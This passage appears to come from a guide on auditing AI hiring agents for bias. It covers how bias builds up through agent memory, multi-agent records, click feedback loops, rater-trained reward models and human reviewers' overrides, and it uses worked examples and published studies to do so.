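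The names of real groups always carry meaning. An inherited association can determine which group an agent tries first, and the agent then explores too little to find evidence against the association. Even without it, the agent would still be prone to form a new one.

### Early luck in an agent's records

Suppose the logistics company's agent also decides whether to recommend each person for driving, packing, loading or office work. In its records, 48 of the 60 drivers from group A succeeded, compared with one of the two from group B. The agent prefers group A for driving because group A's 80% success rate is higher than group B's 50%.

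If we start from the same even curve as in Thompson sampling, group B's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 91%, so the records give no good reason to prefer group A. The company should therefore check how many results are behind each of the agent's comparisons, as well as the success rates. The order of events is also informative. If group B's second driver failed in March and the agent has not recommended anyone from group B for driving since, it may be avoiding the group because of that one failure.

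The stratification index can help find such cases when there are too many groups and jobs to check by eye. A value well above the shuffled baseline may have a cause other than stereotyping, so the company should compare people with the same qualifications.

### Biases that build up in memory

The models in the hiring game learned from a single conversation. Many agents also have long-term memory, which stores notes on past exchanges and retrieves the relevant ones later. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026), by Ma, Wang and colleagues, tested six models with three memory systems over 100 exchanges each.

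The exchanges used ordinary questions, some of which another model had rewritten to include a prejudiced remark. In one type of rewrite, the user blamed a setback at work on the supposed faults of a social group. The agent answered each question and stored the whole exchange. After every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the agent with decisions such as predicting salaries for people who differed only in one attribute, such as race or gender, without letting it store the tests.

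The agents became more biased as their memories filled. Prejudiced remarks about one kind of group also affected decisions about other kinds. For example, remarks about age might influence decisions involving religion. The prejudice came from the simulated users, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would become biased from its own results alone. But it shows how memory can preserve a remark that would otherwise be lost when the conversation ended. If a recruiter at the logistics company complains that people from across town never last, the agent may retrieve the complaint months later and treat it as evidence.

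Ma and colleagues compared two remedies. A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little, and its effect faded as the exchanges continued. Having the agent add a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it worked better, cutting the build-up of bias by more than 50% and its spread between kinds of group by more than 40%. This makes sense, because a standing instruction has to counter a growing number of stored notes, while a tag stays attached to the note that needs it. A company can also read its agent's stored notes, which is much easier than working out what a model has learned in training.

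### Groups of agents

Agents that work together can learn bias from one another. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Yujiao Chen split eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and the agents involved kept a record. Chen then used a series of separate decisions to measure favouritism, defined as the points an agent gave to its own group minus those it gave to the other.

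In earlier experiments, a group name alone produced strong favouritism, but the agents lost nothing by giving. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the median effect of the name fell from about 6 points to about 2 in the 12 OpenAI models that had shown a substantial effect.

The record of past rounds mattered more. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, it added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism when giving was costly. The effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off, and it extended to strangers with the same group name. When Chen replaced the record with one in which everyone shared equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When the record showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent favoured the other side too. This suggests the agents were copying the behaviour around them. If a company lets several hiring agents read one another's decisions, one agent's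 mistake could therefore spread to all of them.

A population of agents can also develop a bias that none of its members has alone. Chen cites experiments with naming games, in which agents try to agree on a name for something. The populations settled on shared names and developed strong collective preferences, even when individual agents showed none. This could happen if, for example, agents chose two names equally often at first but gave up one slightly more readily after a disagreement. Testing each agent's first choice would not reveal the problem, so a company that uses several agents has to test them together.

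Unlike most of the other models in Chen's experiments, the newest ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points almost equally, with or without a record of past rounds. The hiring game, which tested models from 2025 and earlier, therefore doesn't show that every new generation will be more biased than the last. But Astra showed strong favouritism after Chen gave it an invented record of two hostile groups. Sharing points is also easier to do fairly than hiring, because an agent can split ten points evenly but can give a job to only one person.

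## Checking what people's reactions teach the agent

The logistics company has to wait six months to learn whether a new driver stays, but it knows within minutes whether a recruiter clicked on an applicant's profile. Developers often use quick reactions like this as an agent's reward, the number it tries to increase. They can also use ratings, approvals and votes for the better of two answers. But people react to more than quality. If recruiters click less often on equally good applicants from group B, the agent will learn to treat group B's applicants as worse.

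### How a two-point gap in clicks grows

Suppose recruiters click on 10% of the profiles they see from group A and 8% of those from group B, although the applicants are equally good. The agent shows 1,000 profiles in each round, and at first half come from each group. Group A gets 50 clicks and group B gets 40. The agent divides the next round's places in proportion to those clicks, so group A gets 50 / 90, or 55.6%. If a is group A's share in one round, its odds of exposure in the next are

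0.10a / [0.08(1 − a)] = 1.25 × a / (1 − a).

The odds therefore rise by a factor of 1.25 each round. Group A has 75% of the places after five rounds and about 90% after ten, because 1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3. This happens even though the recruiters have not become more prejudiced. Even rates of 10% and 9.5% would give group A about 94% of the places after a year of weekly updates.

The urn model of policing also turned small differences into large ones, but correcting for exposure works less well here. If the agent divided each group's clicks by its views and allocated places in proportion to these rates, group A's share would stop at 55.6%. The remaining gap comes from the recruiters, so adjusting for exposure can't remove it. An agent that put the group with the highest click rate first would do worse, because it would always put group A first.

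### Advertisements and the people who click on them

Online advertising provided early evidence of this problem, though the first well-known study could not confirm the cause. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on Reuters.com, which carried Google's advertisements. The first names had been given mostly to Black babies or mostly to White babies. Many searches brought up advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. Some of these advertisements had neutral wording, while others asked whether the person had been arrested. On Reuters.com, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement that suggested an arrest. Advertisements suggesting an arrest appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for that name.

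An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad's text. Google showed them equally often at first, then favoured the ones that got more clicks. If people clicked on text containing "arrested" more often when it appeared with a Black name, the system would have learned to show that text with Black names. Sweeney raised this only as a question because she had no click data. The advertiser might also have supplied different texts for different names, although its representatives said it had assigned the same texts to groups of last names. The click explanation probably also requires that Google combined click data across names, since few people search for any one private individual.

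In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran their own advertisements on Facebook so they could control the content and the intended audience. They targeted advertisements for different jobs at the same audience and asked Facebook to aim for clicks. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Differences in the price of reaching men and women also skewed delivery in their experiments, but price alone would not make the audience vary so much from job to job.

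To test whether viewers' reactions caused the difference in delivery, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still detect the pictures. Delivery still differed. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would find them relevant. Such predictions draw on how users responded to earlier advertisements, so past clicks could still have shaped them. A company that stops collecting clicks may therefore still be using a model that learned from them.

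Two European equality bodies ruled on Facebook's job advertisements in 2025. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. The campaign groups Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Facebook had shown ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

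France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October. It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), and NDTV quotes a spokesperson saying "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options". Indirect discrimination is judged by a practice's effect, so neither ruling establishes how much of the skew came from clicks, predictions or prices.

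The Dutch institute had taken a similar view of a dating app, Breeze, in 2023. It decided that Breeze had good reason to suspect its matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users and had to prevent this (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*). Although people may choose whom they date, the institute held the company responsible for its algorithm.

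### Star ratings

On gig work platforms, customers' ratings can affect who gets work and how much they earn. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Anikó Hannák and colleagues studied workers' profiles on TaskRabbit and Fiverr and found that Black workers tended to receive lower ratings than other workers with similar records. The researchers could not judge the work itself, so differences in quality might explain part of the gap.

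Better evidence comes from a home-repair platform that changed its rating scale. In *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality* (2025), Tristan Botelho and colleagues report that under a five-star system, non-White workers earned about 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned for the same work. The gap disappeared when the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

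A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose every customer is satisfied, but one in ten gives workers from group B four stars instead of five. Group A averages 5 stars and group B averages 4.9, so an agent that ranks workers by their average rating puts everyone from group A first. If customers could only give a thumbs up or down, every worker would score 100%. But the simpler scale also hides differences between good and excellent work, and it would not help against customers prejudiced enough to give a thumbs down for good work.

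### Users who mean harm

Some people deliberately give an agent bad input. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter. Users sent it many abusive messages, and within a day it was posting racist and sexist remarks. Microsoft withdrew it and blamed a coordinated attack. Learning explains only some of Tay's remarks, because others were text that users had told it to repeat.

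An ordinary recruiter who clicks less often on candidates from group B may not realise it, and the effect shows up only across many clicks. Attackers tend to send a lot of extreme input in a short time, which makes them easier to spot and limit. Suppose 50 people each cast 20 votes on the agent's recommendations and one attacker casts 500. The attacker has cast a third of the votes. If the company counts at most 20 votes from each person, the attacker's share falls to about 2%. But this limit doesn't reduce a prejudice that most voters share.

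### From raters' votes to a reward model

A hiring agent built on a language model has learned from people's reactions even before its first day at work. During post-training, developers often ask people, known as raters, to compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They use these votes to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, set out the standard method. It treats the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z as

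1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r(y) and r(z) are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to fit the votes.

Suppose a woman asks for career advice and two answers are equally good, but 60% of raters prefer the one that recommends a stereotypically female job. Under the formula, the reward model matches these ratings when it scores that answer ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other. The model has no record of why raters preferred the answer, so their stereotype raises its score just as better quality would.

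Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. According to the theory in Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where p(y) is its original probability and β controls how strongly the model follows the reward. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, it will now give the stereotyped answer 60% of the time, just as the raters would choose it. If β is 5, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model gives the stereotyped answer 88% of the time. Strong training can therefore exaggerate a mild preference among raters without any feedback loop.

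### Testing reward models for bias

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. They then used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Every model identified the better answer less often after the translation, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

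It is less clear whether the models also scored the dialect itself lower. In tests by Mire and colleagues, all 17 models scored the original answers higher than the machine-translated ones. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine models scored the African American English version significantly higher and only six scored the mainstream version significantly higher. Awkward wording may have lowered the machine translations' scores, since reviewers had rated part of the translation method only moderately natural. The pairs written or translated by people also had no prompts, which is unusual for a reward model's input.

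A later test with reasoning problems also found no uniform penalty. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same problems in Standard American English and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight models had a significant overall preference for one dialect. On average, they scored algorithm problems higher in Standard American English, but logic and planning problems higher in African American English. The effects were small, and averaging over tasks could easily hide them because opposite preferences cancel out.

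In research at Meta, Demir and colleagues varied race and gender instead. They found that Skywork, a widely used reward model, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. This would do little harm if every answer to a prompt gained the same amount, because a common training method compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers score 7 and 5 when the prompt mentions a man, and 6 and 4 when it mentions a woman. Training favours the first answer in both cases. But if the scores for the woman are 5 and 6, the model learns to give the man the first answer and the woman the second.

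The researchers report that standard training improved answers overall but widened the quality gaps between groups. Yahia and colleagues' sentence tests would not have shown this.

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues compare the answers for both groups in the same prompt. For example, they take the model's answers to a man, change the words that refer to gender and score them as answers to a woman. If these score higher on average than the answers the model gave to women, training penalises the difference. They report that their methods reduced unequal treatment without lowering overall answer quality. They trained the model this way only on questions where race or gender should make no difference, because medical advice, for instance, may need to vary between groups.

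### Whether the raters or the method is at fault

Experiments with image and video generators show that biased votes are enough to bias a reward model. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined votes in which people chose between pictures of men and women doing the same activity. In one dataset, raters preferred the pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities. Before training on that dataset, a model called CLIP scored pictures of women 0.07 standard deviations higher than pictures of men, but afterwards it scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher.

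That comparison cannot separate the effect of the votes from that of the pictures, so the researchers also built two artificial datasets from the same pictures. The man always won in the first, and the woman always won in the second. The reward model trained on the first dataset scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, while the one trained on the second scored women 0.74 higher than men. The researchers then used each reward model to train a video generator that already showed far more men than women. On a measure where 0 means balance and higher values mean more men, the generator's score rose from 0.80 to 0.96 with the first reward model and fell to 0.31 with the second. A biased reward can therefore offset an existing bias, but only if someone knows the size and direction of both.

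How much bias a language model learns from people's votes also depends on the type of reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave two kinds of reward model the same votes on which of two jobs to recommend to a person. They changed a growing share of the votes to favour the stereotypical choice. Standard reward models passed much of this bias on to the language models trained with them. The other kind used a rubric, which scores each answer on many separate criteria, such as accuracy or harshness, and adds up the weighted scores. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed.

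The rubric did not pick up the bias because none of its criteria recorded which gender benefited. One item measured whether a model treated comparable people differently, but not in whose favor, so training on the votes could not produce a preference for sending women into nursing. A stereotype could still enter through another criterion that happened to correlate with it. Some problems are also easier to see in a rubric. In another experiment, the votes came from a language model guided by written principles that discouraged flattery, yet the weight for agreeing with users came out positive for one of the models. The researchers could see this weight and change it, whereas with a standard reward model they would have had to discover the problem by testing.

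Some biases come from the language model a reward model is built on, rather than from the votes or the scoring method. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical votes but started from two different language models, Llama and Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions put relatively more weight on words such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma versions on words such as "love" and "friends". More votes narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together. The study found differences in values rather than unequal treatment of groups, but a stereotype from the original training data could survive in the same way.

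These three studies show that changing the votes can change the bias. None of them had different panels judge the same answers, so they don't show that more diverse raters would remove it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models represented the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes, and that asking a model to take a particular group's view was not enough to fix this. To find the cause, a developer could keep the method and starting model fixed while new raters judge the same answers, then keep the votes fixed and change the method.

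### Checking each human signal

The logistics company can begin by listing every human reaction that reaches its agent, including indirect ones such as how long a recruiter spends on a profile. For each one, it should ask what might affect the reaction besides the person's quality, and find a way to compare reactions to equally good people from different groups.

| Signal | What else may affect it | A comparison at equal quality |
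|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' clicks | Name, photograph, place in the list | The same profile with different names, in random positions |
| Approvals and rejections | A recruiter's habits or strictness | The same application with different names, within each recruiter's cases |
| Supervisors' ratings | Personal liking, the shift someone works | Drivers with equal results on the driving test |
| Votes on the agent's messages | Who bothers to vote, hostile users | The same message to people from each group |
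| Votes behind the language model | Raters' stereotypes | The same answer in prompts that name different groups |

The company probably cannot see the votes behind a model it has bought, and may not have access to the reward model either. It can still run the paraphrase test on the finished agent.

Small differences take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,200 views of profiles from each group. It could ask recruiters to review invented profiles, but people may behave more carefully when they know it is a test. Randomising names on real applications would be more realistic, but could harm the applicants.

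If the signal differs between groups, the company can reweight it, which makes sense if the signal still contains useful information. In the earlier example, counting each click on group B as 1.25 clicks would stop the runaway. But the overall rates would also be 10% and 8% if half the recruiters clicked on 10% of both groups and the other half clicked on 10% of group A and 6% of group B. In that case, it would be better to leave out the prejudiced recruiters' clicks than to adjust everyone's. Identifying one such recruiter would take about 700 views of each group, so this is practical only for recruiters who see many profiles.

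The company can also ask narrower questions. A recruiter could record whether an applicant has a licence and a year's experience, rather than rating the applicant's "fit" from one to five. Supervisors could report accidents and late deliveries instead of giving an overall impression. These answers leave less room for prejudice, although a supervisor may still record one driver's mistakes more diligently than another's.

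Dropping the signal is best if it is a poor measure of quality. The company can check whether, within each group, applicants who get more clicks do better on the driving test. If they do not, the clicks add no information about quality that would justify their bias. The company then has to retrain the agent without the old clicks. It should also repeat the checks on any signals it keeps, since recruiters who work with a biased agent can become more biased themselves.

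## Checking how people act on the agent's advice

Even if the company keeps recruiters' reactions out of the agent's training data, recruiters still decide what to do with each recommendation. They can follow biased advice, override the advice more often for one group, or gradually adopt the agent's bias. Uneven overriding can make hiring decisions unfair even when the agent is fair, while the other two responses only pass on a bias the agent already has.

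### A fair agent and an uneven recruiter

Suppose the hiring agent recommends half of the applicants from each group, so an audit of the agent alone would give an adverse impact ratio of 1. The recruiter then rejects 10% of the recommended candidates from group A and 30% of those from group B. The final selection rates are 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.78.

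Suppose the company logs each override as the correct answer. The retrained agent then recommends 45% of group A and 35% of group B, and the recruiter still rejects 10% of the recommended candidates in group A and 30% in group B. The final rates fall to 40.5% and 24.5%, a ratio of 0.60. Another round of retraining and overrides lowers the ratio to 0.47.

Recruiters can also add applicants whom the agent passed over. If this recruiter had added 10% of the passed-over applicants from group A and 2% of those from group B in the first round, the final rates would have been 50% and 36%, and the ratio 0.72. A log that contains only rejections would not show these additions.

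### Reading the same score differently

Much of the early evidence about overrides comes from courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people use such scores with 554 online participants. They built a tool that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, using age, type of offence and criminal record but not race. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants, which did mention race, and estimated the same risk. Only some participants saw the tool's prediction.

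For each defendant, the researchers measured the tool's influence as

(t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the tool's prediction, and t and c are the average estimates of people who did and did not see it. A value of 0 means that people ignored the tool, and 1 means that they adopted its prediction. When the tool predicted a lower risk than people did on their own, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and White defendants. When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones.

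Participants also departed from the tool's predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. They went above the prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants, and below it 29% of the time for Black defendants and 37% for White defendants.

These departures did not depend significantly on race once the researchers accounted for other details, such as previous convictions. But the tool had already used those details, so participants were counting them twice. Black defendants had longer records on average, so the double counting raised the estimates for them more. A recruiter could make the same mistake by marking down an applicant for an employment gap that the agent has already penalised.

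The tool improved people's predictions, but the tool alone still did better. Participants without it gave false alarms for 17.7% of the defendants who stayed out of trouble, compared with 14.8% for participants who used it and 10.1% for the tool alone. People who felt more confident tended to do worse. The participants were not judges, and the extra increase for Black defendants was small, about one percentage point of estimated risk. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on this line of research, also mentions experiments on lending and describes participants who became more biased and more averse to risk when they saw such scores.

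### Judges in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky passed a law recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring them to pay bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that about 90% of cases had such scores, but judges had been waiving payment in only 32% of them. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

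The judges were also more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black, according to 2019 research described by The Intercept (2020). Megan Stevenson, who has studied the reform, told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for White defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

It is less clear whether the reform widened racial disparities overall. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research that found it did, while Green and Chen cite a study that found no effect. Uneven overrides alone cannot show whether the disparity grew, because judges who already treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with similar records could override the new advice unevenly and leave the disparity unchanged. An investigator therefore needs to know what people decided before they had the agent's advice.

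Judges may follow advice without finding it convincing. Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before the law added recommendations, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could estimate the effect of the recommendations alone. The recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. In slides on the same research, Albright adds that judges still departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants with the same score. A recruiter might likewise follow the agent's advice because a bad hire is easier to excuse if the agent recommended it.

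### People who followed a biased agent

Kentucky's judges often ignored lenient advice, but participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment followed biased advice closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 people, covering 16 occupations. Each task showed five male applicants: two White men, two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) and one clearly unqualified man. A separate panel rated the four qualified men's CVs as similarly good.

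Participants had four minutes to choose three applicants. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick both members of one group and one member of the other, so the researchers recorded which group was in the majority. They simulated the AI's advice. For moderate bias, they copied the average preference for White applicants that they had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. For severe bias, they recommended both members of one group and nobody from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

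| AI advice | How often the advice favoured White applicants | How often people favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9.3% |

The resistance to extreme bias that Marin-Llobet and colleagues mention was slight. People still went along with severe bias about nine times in ten.

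Even someone who followed the advice had to choose one person from the other group, so the 90% figure is not White applicants' share of the places. Under severe bias in favour of White applicants, about 95% of them and 55% of the others went through, an adverse impact ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71.

Scepticism only partly protected participants from the AI's bias. Those who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against those applicants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. People who first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, chose candidates who defied racial stereotypes about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so this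 is weak support for bias training. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says she does not want to put all the responsibility on people who use AI.

The experiment may overstate how readily a recruiter would follow bad advice. Four of the CVs were equally good, so people could use the recommendation to break the tie without leaving the employer with a worse candidate. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject obviously wrong advice.

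### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Professional recruiters in Denmark chose more balanced lists than the AI they worked with. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, and could then search the database by hand. The search results hid names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

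The researchers divided the share of women selected by the share of men selected. They calculated both shares from everyone whose CV was online, not only people qualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 may partly be because men and women tend to work in different occupations.

| Who made the selection | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
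| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers conclude that people and AI together were fairer than either alone. The evidence for this is weak because recruiters chose when to check the list. The AI's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. The AI worked the same way in both cases, so the vacancies or the available candidates must have differed. This difference could explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854.

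There is better evidence that the recruiters corrected some of the AI's bias, because it comes from the same vacancies. The people they viewed on the AI's list had a ratio of 0.650, while those they then contacted had a ratio of 0.791. Women on the list were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as men to be contacted. If the AI had held women to a stricter standard, the women on the list would have been better qualified on average, and recruiters could have favoured them on merit alone. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may also have wanted a more diverse list, consciously or not. Jobindex does not know who eventually got the jobs.

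### Learning the agent's bias

A recruiter who works with a biased agent may learn its bias and make biased decisions even before seeing its advice on a new candidate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested for this kind of learning in experiments with 1,401 participants in all.

In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad than happy, but people called 53% of all the groups sad. A neural network trained on these answers called 65% of new groups sad.

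Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and later with the network. When working with the network, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The share of groups they called sad in their initial answers rose from 49.9% alone to 56.3% with the network, and reached 61.4% by the end. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same group, so they were not simply copying it.

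The network exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on other sets of answers with the same 3-point lean towards "sad".

| Training answers | Share correct | Network's lean towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 50 points |

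When the answers used as labels are random, the faces don't help predict them. If 53% of the labels are "sad", a network that randomly predicts "sad" 53% of the time will match the label 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time, while one that always predicts "sad" will match it 53% of the time. Training rewards the network for matching, so it learns to predict "sad" every time. Recruiters' decisions are also inconsistent, so a hiring agent that learns from them could turn a slight preference into a strong one.

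The bias didn't grow in the same way when people replaced the network. Participants who studied other people's answers later called 54.8% of new groups sad, not significantly more than the original 53%. People who then saw these participants' answers did not become measurably more biased. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the network.

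The network had more influence partly because its bias was stronger and partly because people knew it was an AI. By the end, participants called 55.3% of the groups sad when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up with different people. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, could generally tell how much the tool had influenced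 them. Because these findings conflict, a company should not rely on recruiters' own accounts of how much the agent influenced them.

Judging faces and dots is very different from hiring, but Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect on a social judgement. They showed people pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted White men. When participants were asked which of six people in photographs was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

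### Advice that goes against a stereotype

If people learn from an agent, the agent might also make them less biased. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested both possibilities in four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose character traits to describe strangers in photographs, 24 on their own and another 24 with what they believed were an AI's recommendations. To measure stereotyping, the researchers used an earlier panel's ratings of how strongly each trait was associated with men or women.

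Advice that matched gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted stereotypes eliminated and effectively reversed their initial bias, but had less influence overall. In two of the experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions based on the traits, which made the advice that contradicted stereotypes more persuasive than the traits alone did.

For high-status jobs in Wilson and colleagues' study, severely biased advice was about equally persuasive in either direction. This may differ from Allan and colleagues' result because Wilson and colleagues' participants had no measurable preference without advice, whereas Allan and colleagues' participants began with one. A photograph also gives little evidence of a stranger's character, so they had little reason to resist either kind of advice. A company should be wary of using biased advice to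 correct a bias, because it could create one in the other direction.

### When human review helps

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from child-protection hotlines, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares decisions before and after one hotline introduced a risk tool. The share of reports that staff chose to investigate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children, and staff seemed equally willing to follow the tool for both. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to these shifts. *Ghosting the Machine* describes more direct evidence from Pennsylvania, where call screeners reduced a tool's disparity between Black and White children by considering each case as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations.

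A reviewer probably needs useful information that the agent lacks. Call screeners could draw on details beyond the score. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants saw little more than the facts the tool had already used, plus race and gender, and they made its predictions worse. Hiding group membership as far as possible, as Jobindex did, probably also helps.

Time may also matter. Wilson and colleagues gave people about a minute for each qualified applicant. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who searched by hand rose from 0.687 among the people they viewed to 0.813 among those they contacted after a closer look. Kaya and Bogers suspect that heavy workloads explain why the results varied from month to month. Albright's findings suggest that blame matters too, because reviewers who have to justify a decision only when it goes against the advice have a reason to follow the advice.

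None of these studies varied all of these conditions while keeping the people and the task the same, so the relative importance of the conditions is uncertain. Reviewers can also narrow or widen the gap between groups, by very different amounts. If an agent's adverse impact ratio is 0.7 and the recruiter accepts its recommendations from group B 1.2 times as often as those from group A, the final ratio is 0.84. With the uneven recruiter from the first example, it is 0.54. Even if the law requires a company to provide human oversight, the company still has to measure the effect of that oversight.

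### Comparing the advice with the decision

The company should log the agent's advice and the recruiter's final decision separately, so that the decision never overwrites the advice. It should also log the applicant's group, the recruiter's identity, the time spent and the reason for any override. Recruiters don't need to see the group records.

Estimating an agent's errors separately from those of the people it advises can change where the bias appears to come from. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) does this for a risk tool and the judges who used it. The tool almost never flagged defendants who would have stayed out of trouble and appeared in court, but judges wrongly detained an estimated 39.7% of White defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants. Improving the tool would have prevented few of those detentions unless it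 also changed how judges used the tool.

The company should then compare override rates by group, both for candidates the agent recommended and for those it did not. It should do this for each recruiter as well as overall, because the overall rates can be misleading. Here is an invented example for recommended candidates.

| Recruiter | Group A rejected | Group B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient recruiter | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
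| Strict recruiter | 3 of 10 (30%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Both | 12 of 100 (12%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

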